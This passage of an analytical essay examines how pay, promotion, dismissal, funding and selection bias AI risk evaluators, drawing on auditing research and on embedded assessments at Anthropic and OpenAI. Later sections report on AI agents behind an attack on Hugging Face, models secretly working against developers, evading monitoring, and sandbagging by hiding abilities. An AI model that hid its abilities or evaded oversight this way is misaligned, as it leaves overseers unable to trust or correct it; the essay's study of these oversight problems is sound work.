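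His answer is candid, but the plan relies on someone who holds shares to decide when they have become a problem, possibly when that decision would cost him most. A company could help by letting staff agree in advance that their shares will convert to cash if they take on a role in release decisions.

Carlsmith also distinguished several policies that people often treat as one. A company might pay nobody in shares, or pay safety staff only in cash while keeping their total pay equal to everyone else's. It might instead pay safety staff substantially less than others. He pointed out that this would make safety work less attractive than work on making models more powerful, especially to researchers who care about money as well as safety, and he thought this group might include many strong researchers. A company might also leave pay as it is, with informal pressure on safety staff to give up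 their shares.

Another Anthropic employee thought shares had a tiny effect on his judgement compared with his social circle, his high-status job and living near other people in the industry. The experiments partly support him, because agents in the simulated company sale took their client's side even for a flat fee. But those agents and the forensic experts badly underestimated their own bias, so his view is weak evidence that the shares had little effect.

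Giving shares to charity doesn't solve the problem either. The same employee said he had pledged half of his, and that Anthropic matches such gifts three to one for its early staff. If an early employee with $2 million in shares pledges half, the charity stands to receive $4 million, including the match. A 5% fall in the share price then costs the employee $50,000 and the charity $200,000. An employee who cares deeply about the charity may feel more pressure than one who kept all their shares.

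AI developers don't appear to have adopted Scholl's proposal. In 2024 their job advertisements offered shares to safety staff as well as other staff, and no leading developer has announced that it pays its risk evaluators only in cash. A director can ask how much of the evaluators' pay comes in shares, how much they already own in shares, and how much a one-month delay would probably cost them. The shares they already own matter as much as future grants, and may include shares in a former employer that would gain if their current employer were delayed.

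### What a bonus should reward

A company that stops rewarding evaluators for its own success still has to decide what to reward instead. It could reward the number of problems they find, the accuracy of their judgements once the truth is known, or the quality of their work whatever they conclude, but staff can game all three.

| Reward | How staff can game it | What limits the gaming |
|---|---|---|
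| Findings | Split one fault into several, exaggerate how serious it is, look where faults are easy to find | An outsider grades each fault after reproducing it |
| Accuracy | Choose easy questions, predict that rare disasters won't happen, keep statements vague | The company sets the questions and requires probabilities |
| Work quality | Produce neat paperwork, copy whatever the reviewers like | Reviewers repeat a sample of the tests |

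Rewarding people for the faults they find works well for a narrow search whose results someone else can confirm. For example, an outside researcher might earn $20,000 for showing how to get past a safeguard. Such rewards work badly for an overall judgement of risk, because an evaluator who truthfully reports that a model is safe gets no reward.

Accuracy is closer to what a board wants, but it is hard to measure. If one model in 100 causes serious harm, an evaluator who calls every model safe will be right 99% of the time. Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities help with this problem, but they require known outcomes, and a successful warning can prevent the harm that would have confirmed it. Evaluators may also have changed jobs before the results come in.

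One reply to Scholl suggested paying evaluators nothing until someone proves them right, then giving them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings. It would also leave evaluators dependent on other income in the meantime, perhaps from someone with a stake in what they find.

Rewarding the quality of the work fits the European rule for banks and gives evaluators no direct reason to prefer either answer. Its weakness is that reviewers may judge a test more harshly when its result is unwelcome. A company can reduce this bias by having reviewers grade the test plan before the team runs the test. Afterward, they can check whether the team followed the plan and whether someone else gets the same results from the same records.

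For most evaluators, a good arrangement would be a high fixed salary and a small bonus for work quality. The company can also base a small part of the bonus on how many planted faults an evaluator catches. If that part were large, evaluators would spend their time hunting for planted faults and neglect the real ones.

### Promotion and the next job

Fixed pay doesn't help much if evaluators' careers depend on pleasing the people they assess. Internal auditors face this problem at companies where promising staff train for management by spending a couple of years in internal audit. Messier and colleagues reported in 2011 that these companies paid higher fees to their outside auditors, who thought such internal auditors less objective but no less competent. DeZoort, Houston and Peters found in a 2001 experiment that outside auditors could also be warier of internal auditors whose bonuses were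 linked to company performance.

Christ and colleagues found in 2015 that financial reporting was poorer at companies that moved staff through internal audit on the way to management. The difference was smaller at companies with other controls to compensate, such as a strong audit committee. This is stronger evidence of bias among internal auditors than outside auditors' suspicions are. But the promotions may not be the whole cause, because companies that treat audit as a training ground may also care less about audit in general.

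An AI company will want people to move between building and testing models, because recent experience of building models helps people design better tests. The risk of a biased assessment is greatest when an evaluator hopes to join the team whose model is under review. The company could bar evaluators from joining that team for a year after they last assess its work, but let them join other teams. A longer ban would protect their judgement better but would put off good candidates.

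Promotion inside the safety function can create the opposite bias. If a company gives higher grades only to people who manage large teams, an evaluator who wants to advance has to make the unit grow, and alarming findings help it grow. The company can offer a second route in which an expert with no staff reaches the same grade and salary as the manager of 30 people. Someone outside the unit should decide these promotions, based on work samples that include both reassuring and alarming conclusions.

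Fixed terms can protect the head of a safety function, especially if the term is long and can't be renewed. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single six-year term removes that reason, though by the fifth year the head may be thinking about the next employer. A year's pay at the end would let the head leave without first finding a job at a company in the industry.

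Rotating more junior evaluators between products also reduces the loyalty they build up towards one product team. If a team of six replaces two evaluators each year, the other four still know the product's history. Replacing all six at once would remove their shared assumptions, but also much of the team's knowledge of the product.

### Dismissal and exit

Paying evaluators in cash won't protect them if they lose their unvested cash when the company dismisses them. For someone with $2 million unvested, raising an alarm that increases the chance of dismissal by five percentage points has an expected cost of $100,000, the same as the loss from the fall in the share price in the earlier case. To avoid this, the company can promise to pay the money in full to anyone it dismisses, unless the dismissal is for serious misconduct.

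Executives could then allege misconduct to avoid paying. After dismissals like those at OpenAI in October 2026, outsiders can't easily tell whether an employee broke the rules or the allegation is a pretext. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an arbitrator both sides accept, should therefore judge the allegation before the employee loses the money.

Banking regulators are adding protection for senior control staff. Simmons & Simmons' *EBA consults on Guidelines on internal governance under CRD6 and DORA* describes a draft European rule that an EU branch of a non-EU bank should not remove its head of risk, compliance or audit without approval from the head office's board. Under another proposal, on which the European Banking Authority (EBA) consulted until May 2026, supervisors would assess whether the people appointed to lead these functions at large banks are suitable.

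An AI company could require a board vote before anyone dismisses the head of safety or cuts their pay. A board that shares the executives' view could still approve either, but the directors would have to hear the head's account first. Protection shouldn't be absolute, because an evaluator who does careless work is also a danger. The company could still dismiss such a person quickly if it showed the board examples of careless work, including some from assessments whose conclusions management liked.

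The terms on which staff leave a company also affect what they say while they work there. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have existed. The company dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

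A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. If an employee has $2 million in vested shares and sees a 10% chance of losing them by speaking out, the expected cost is $200,000. Because the agreements also required their terms to be kept secret, the public couldn't tell whether former staff were silent because they were satisfied or afraid.

The law has since changed in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who assess critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law helps most in extreme cases, and an evaluator who thinks a team has run too few tests but can't point to a specific danger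 may get little protection.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, and companies need them to protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A board can check that nobody uses them for anything else. It should read the exit agreement, ask how many safety staff have signed one in the past year, and have a non-executive director interview each departing member of the safety staff.

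## Choosing and paying outside assessors

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the company's executives for promotion. But if those executives choose the assessor, pay the fee and decide whether to rehire them, the assessor still has a reason to please the executives. A randomised trial in India tested a remedy.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm couldn't check the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for a false report.

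Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but honest measurements at a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the results. The researchers sent engineers to repeat the measurements at a sample of these factories. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors reported that 73% were just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

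The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
- **Fixed pay from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from money raised for the study, enough to cover honest work and a small profit.
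- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. These colleges could not audit the factories themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

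An auditor who faked the readings at one factory had a 20% chance of a back-check there, while one who faked them at ten factories had about an 89% chance of a back-check at one or more of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The share of such reports was about 5%, compared with 29% in the old system. Some of them still cheated. As a group, they placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

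Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

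Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A board that chooses an evaluator for good character but doesn't change the incentives could still get a biased report.

### Why one part may not work alone

The researchers introduced all the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They can't say how much of the 80% came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or paying for accuracy.

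The researchers do have weaker evidence on two of the parts. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise this step, so something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check, which suggests that checking has some effect of its own.

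Random assignment, back-checks and the higher fee probably depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and make up the readings as before. At the old fee, randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements. An AI company that pays a generous fixed fee to an evaluator it chose has copied only one of the three parts, and shouldn't expect anything like an 80% improvement.

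Evidence from credit ratings also suggests that the source of payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to payment in advance. An agency paid in advance keeps its fee even if the client dislikes the rating, but it can still lose the client's next job.

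The lessons from Gujarat apply only partly to AI companies. Engineers could measure a factory's pollution a second time, but nobody can directly measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. A back-check can still repeat many of the tests used to estimate that probability, such as those measuring how many hacking tasks a model completes or how often a monitor notices misbehaviour.

The other difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once. If a damning report on an AI model has no consequences, more honest reporting won't make the model safer.

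### Disclosing the conflict instead

A cheaper remedy is to have assessors disclose their conflicts of interest so that readers can allow for them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins after a brief look at it. Advisers who had seen the jar more closely suggested a figure, and some of them earned more if the volunteer guessed high. These advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to correct for the exaggeration.

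Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel entitled to exaggerate because they gave fair warning, or may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both explanations.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk of serious harm, and an evaluator who wants more work from the developer reports 8%. If the evaluator has to disclose that interest at the start of the report, they might feel free to report 5%. A board that adds two percentage points to correct for the conflict would then arrive at 7%, which is less accurate than the 8% it would have received without the disclosure.

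Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. They also acknowledge evidence that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he has a reputation to defend.

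Disclosure is most useful to someone who can still choose a different assessor. METR, for example, has disclosed that its staff have personal ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. A board that reads this before appointing an evaluator can look for one without such ties, but someone who reads it in a finished report cannot tell how far to adjust the estimate.

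### What Anthropic promised and arranged

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

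Anthropic and OpenAI also promised evaluators the freedom to publish, but two people familiar with their private negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

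The companies were right to worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. But a reader may need the details a company wants to keep secret in order to judge the danger. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This might prevent leaks, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on a single company for access. Another proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which could make other employees less willing to talk to the evaluators.

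In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic chose Faculty, pays it and has other business with Accenture, so a harsh report could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. He probably means it, but the forensic experts and auditors in the role experiments were biased despite their good intentions.

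Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), is stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

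METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design. METR can then describe what kind of information it removed and say whether it thought the removal was justified. These terms are clearly better than OpenAI's terms for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed in June 2026 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of that post.

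METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators on the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those on the lowest, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides build a working relationship. A new evaluator who wants more access and freedom therefore has a reason not to annoy Anthropic, much like an employee who hopes for promotion.

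Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all, because the public would learn something if Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report. But METR has a reason to avoid a confrontation that would end its access.

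### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz quotes the published terms, which differ in length and scope:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test the company's claims that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the models' written reasoning would reveal it.
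- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within agreed limits. The two also plan a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.
- **Transluce**, a research lab, has six weeks to judge how good and how complete OpenAI's alignment tests are. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also cover how the results influence release decisions.
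- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and fix problems. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

Apollo's team will have about 500 working days between them, much more than outsiders had after the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated that incident at OpenAI for six days in total, or at most 18 working days between them.

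But the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman described in September. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

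METR had asked for more access in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes its proposal, which said assessors should ideally have access to code and systems "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The magazine objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine also has an interest, but the published terms support its objection.

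OpenAI can also limit what the assessors publish. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, and has made a similar promise about those requests. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept these promises unless they see what was withheld or redacted. OpenAI and Apollo could let an independent lawyer with technical advisers read that material and settle disputes.

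Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours. But suppose an employee says that a manager stopped a safety test before it produced a bad result, and nobody kept a record. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report only that it asked for confirmation, didn't get it and had to limit its conclusions.

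Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test, so the public has reason to care about these models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step, partly because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. But the company was under pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI tied the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord, and that California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its AI agents. Such pressure can fade, so the follow-up assessments in 2027 will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions than the announcement.

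### Dismissals that may discourage staff from talking

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in early October. The dismissals also affected the outside assessors, because Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes one of the dismissed researchers. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard walked him out. He says the only reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

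Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns at the company.

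In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI accused all three safety researchers it had fired of mishandling sensitive information and of a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedded assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement at length.

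Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make its employees more cautious with outsiders, because they don't know what the three did wrong. If 20 employees know about a serious fault and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an assessor, the assessor has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear halves each employee's chance of mentioning it, the assessor's chance falls to 64%. It falls further, to 23%, if the assessor can speak to only five of the 20.

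OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing individual cases. It could publish a list of what employees may never share with an assessor, promise in writing that they can share anything else, and let someone outside management decide whether an employee has broken the rule. Assessors could report how many employees they asked to interview and how many of those requests OpenAI refused.

### Who funds the evaluators

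METR refuses payment from AI developers, which removes the direct incentive that Gujarat's factories gave their auditors. But it accepts free use of their models for testing, and it needs donors. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR announced $71 million of new funding commitments over the six months to September 2026. The article doubles this to an annual rate of $142 million, which may be far too high, since donors often spread a commitment over several years.

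METR raised the money during a period that included the Hugging Face attack. If alarming events attract donations, METR has an interest as an organization in finding danger, even though it is a nonprofit. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, its head, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. It may therefore gain more from a reputation that attracts good researchers than from another $10 million.

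The need for access can push METR towards reassurance. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they didn't receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last of their three visits. They later said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone, although they stood by the findings. According to Reuters, they also said that some of their decisions about the text were shaped by fear of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. Because this admission goes against their own interest, it is good evidence that the prospect of future access can influence a report even when the developer doesn't pay the assessors.

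Donors can have a stake in the companies too. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the stake could be as large as 0.8% of the company. A stake of that size would be worth about $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the nonprofit about $77 million, more than the total commitments METR announced in six months.

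The writer Kevin Bass alleges that this wealth supports METR through related foundations, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says his foundation owns all the shares and he doesn't benefit from them personally. That removes his private financial motive, but the foundation would still have less to give away if a damaging review lowered the share price.

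The allegation also needs evidence that the money reaches METR and affects its work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay critical of how the field is funded, says METR deliberately sought donors outside the usual network. The essay's totals for AI safety grants contradict each other, so its figures need checking. It also describes SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices and gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score three times, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the allegation.

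Neither the ranking nor the downgrades show what score Anthropic deserved. A fairer test would have two groups of evaluators score the same records with the company's name removed. One group would have donors who own Anthropic shares, and the other would not. If the group with those donors regularly gave Anthropic better scores, the donors' stakes would be a plausible cause.

Relying on a few donors is risky even if none of them owns shares. The same essay reports that Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Redwood had savings, but an evaluator without them might have to choose its next project to suit whichever donor was still interested.

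### How the AI arrangements compare with Gujarat's

| | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor's work | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Auditor reports to the factory and regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings | Auditor reports to the factory and regulator |
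| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No back-check announced | Terms unsettled in October; Anthropic can approve new evaluators' reports |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and office space | No back-check announced | METR, after narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR's donors pay for its work; the other three assessors' funding is unclear | No back-check announced | The assessors, after redactions and within limits that vary by agreement |

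METR's payment arrangements are the closest to Gujarat's new system, and its freedom to publish when it assesses Anthropic is valuable. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors, and neither has arranged for anyone to repeat part of the work. OpenAI has four assessors, but each examines a different subject, so if Apollo misses something in its tests, Transluce is unlikely to notice.

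Goodfire shows why the choice of assessor matters. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of good motives. But an assessor still has a reason to stay on friendly terms with a client that might make another offer. A lottery would at least stop the client from picking that assessor.

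### A central pool for AI assessments

The six companies that signed the White House accord could pay for assessments together. Suppose each paid $20 million a year into a pool, an assessment cost $4 million, and repeating part of it cost another $1 million. The pool could fund 24 assessments a year, each with a partial repeat, or four per company. Each company would owe the same amount no matter how harsh the reports on it were, and could not withdraw its money early.

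Whoever ran the pool would list the evaluators qualified for each subject, remove those with close ties to the company under review, and pick one at random. The field is so small that some lists might contain only one or two names. In those cases, random selection would achieve little and the back-check would matter more. A government institute could do the back-check, provided it didn't compete for the assessments, just as Gujarat's engineering colleges couldn't audit the factories they checked.

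A second evaluator should rerun the tests most likely to change the verdict, as well as a random sample. If the first evaluator reports that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks and the second finds that it completed 31, someone has to explain the gap before the company relies on either number. Pay for accuracy could reward results that others can repeat, but it shouldn't reward agreement with another evaluator's overall risk estimate, because evaluators would then gain by giving the answer they expected everyone else to give.

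A single company can act without waiting for its rivals. Its independent directors can draw up a shortlist of assessors and choose one at random. They can pay the whole fee in advance and sign a contract for several assessments that executives can't cancel after the first unfavorable one. They can also set aside a fifth of the money for a second evaluator, with different funders and colleagues, to recheck the work.

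California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and to report how involved outside evaluators were in assessing each new model. This makes it easier to notice a developer that uses none. But the law still lets developers choose and pay their evaluators, the arrangement that made Gujarat's old audits unreliable. A stronger audit law would also have to specify who appoints the auditor, where the fee comes from, and who repeats part of the work.

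## Judging a risk report written inside an AI company

Even when outsiders assess an AI model, most of what a board or regulator reads about its dangers comes from the company that built it. Six questions, in this order, help to judge a company's own risk report:

1. Who wrote it, and what did they stand to gain?
2. Did the company fix its danger thresholds before it saw the results?
3. What result would have changed the conclusion?
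4. Which judgements rest on opinion?
5. Did an outsider repeat any of the work?
6. How good were the authors' earlier judgements?

Anthropic has published enough for readers to try judging its risk assessments. It issued a Risk Report in February 2026 and another, 186 pages long, on 14 August. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes what changed. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against what its developers intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from AI speeding up research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

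### Who wrote it and what they stood to gain

Readers can fill in the table of incentives more easily when a report is signed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) names its authors and its two internal reviewers, so a reader can find out whether any of them also builds the models. According to Anthropic (2025), its technical staff and METR could read the passages it cut from the public version, and it asked METR and an internal stress-testing team whether the cuts were appropriate. With that many readers, a lie would be hard to sustain. But Anthropic's staff share the authors' employer interest, so they are less likely to notice a sincere bias.

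In August 2026 Anthropic was three months from selling shares to the public, and its staff had a clear interest in a low risk rating. Raising the rating from "very low" to "low" therefore went against their interest, though that change does a company little harm. The failures Anthropic disclosed in the same report probably did more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Anthropic revealed alarming things that it could have kept quiet. Those admissions deserve more trust than the report's reassurances.

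The August report also contains a review by Claude. Claude's approval would be weak evidence, since Anthropic trained it and the report is partly about how far to trust it, but its criticisms are more useful because readers can check them. According to Mowshowitz, one criticism was that Anthropic knows what its safety tests measure and may end up improving the scores more than the behaviour.

### Whether the thresholds came before the results

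Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic revised the policy four times between the two Risk Reports, with three revisions between early April and late May (Anthropic, 2026) and another on 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Anthropic's revision of 2 April clarified what its policy meant by AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers had pointed out that this could refer to the growth in AI's abilities or to researchers' productivity. Suppose AI doubles each researcher's productivity, but the company has no extra computing power, so its models improve only 40% faster. The company has then crossed the threshold under the productivity reading, but not under the abilities reading. Anthropic said it had always meant the growth in abilities, which is probably the harder threshold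 to reach.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a model used to cross it by giving significant help to people planning an attack, but now has to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better. Mowshowitz says the new threshold is strictly harder to meet, and objects that the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification when the policy itself called it a revision.

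The test for automated research also changed. In February Anthropic asked whether its model could replace an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz writes that by August, substantial numbers of engineers were saying AI might replace junior staff within several months. But in the August report, Anthropic claims only that Claude can't "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". A model could replace an entry-level researcher without being able to replace the whole research staff, so a risk rated "low" in August may be greater than one rated "low" in February.

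Anthropic can have good reasons to change a threshold. As Mowshowitz grants, a company that could never relax a rule would only write lenient ones. The simplest safeguard is to report results against both the old and the new wording for a year. If a model crosses only the old threshold, the board will know that it stayed under the new one because the definition changed.

### What result would have changed the conclusion

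Anthropic answers this question most clearly for automated research. Its CoBench test measures how often a model finds the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that one of its models, Mythos Preview, could handle reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

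Model 2 scores eight points higher than Mythos Preview and about 22 points below Anthropic's 85% threshold, so roughly three more eight-point improvements would reach it. A board can ask now what Anthropic will do at 70% and at 80%. It should also ask when Anthropic chose 85%, because a threshold set after the scores came in is much less useful.

The case on misalignment is harder to test. Bowman and his co-authors had already found that such a case tends to break into many small claims. One of them recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that they ended up defending a few dozen instead of three big ones. The August report has eight main claims, with many smaller ones beneath them. A reader short of time can look for the claim that the others depend on. In this report, that claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic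 accepts that many of its other claims would fail without it.

The evidence for this claim is that the models did badly when testers asked them to reason without writing their thoughts down or to disguise what they were doing. But a model that was good at hiding its abilities might also do badly, on purpose. Anthropic should therefore state which result would make it abandon the claim. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the report's promise that Anthropic would pay for stronger defences "if required", and asks what would count as requiring them.

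Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent security incidents, even though it still thought its original argument probably supported a rating of "very low". This suggests that the argument leaves out something important, since it did not account for those incidents.

### Which judgements rest on opinion

Anthropic's February finding on automated research rested mainly on a staff survey, because its models had already reached the top of most of its tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic then reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

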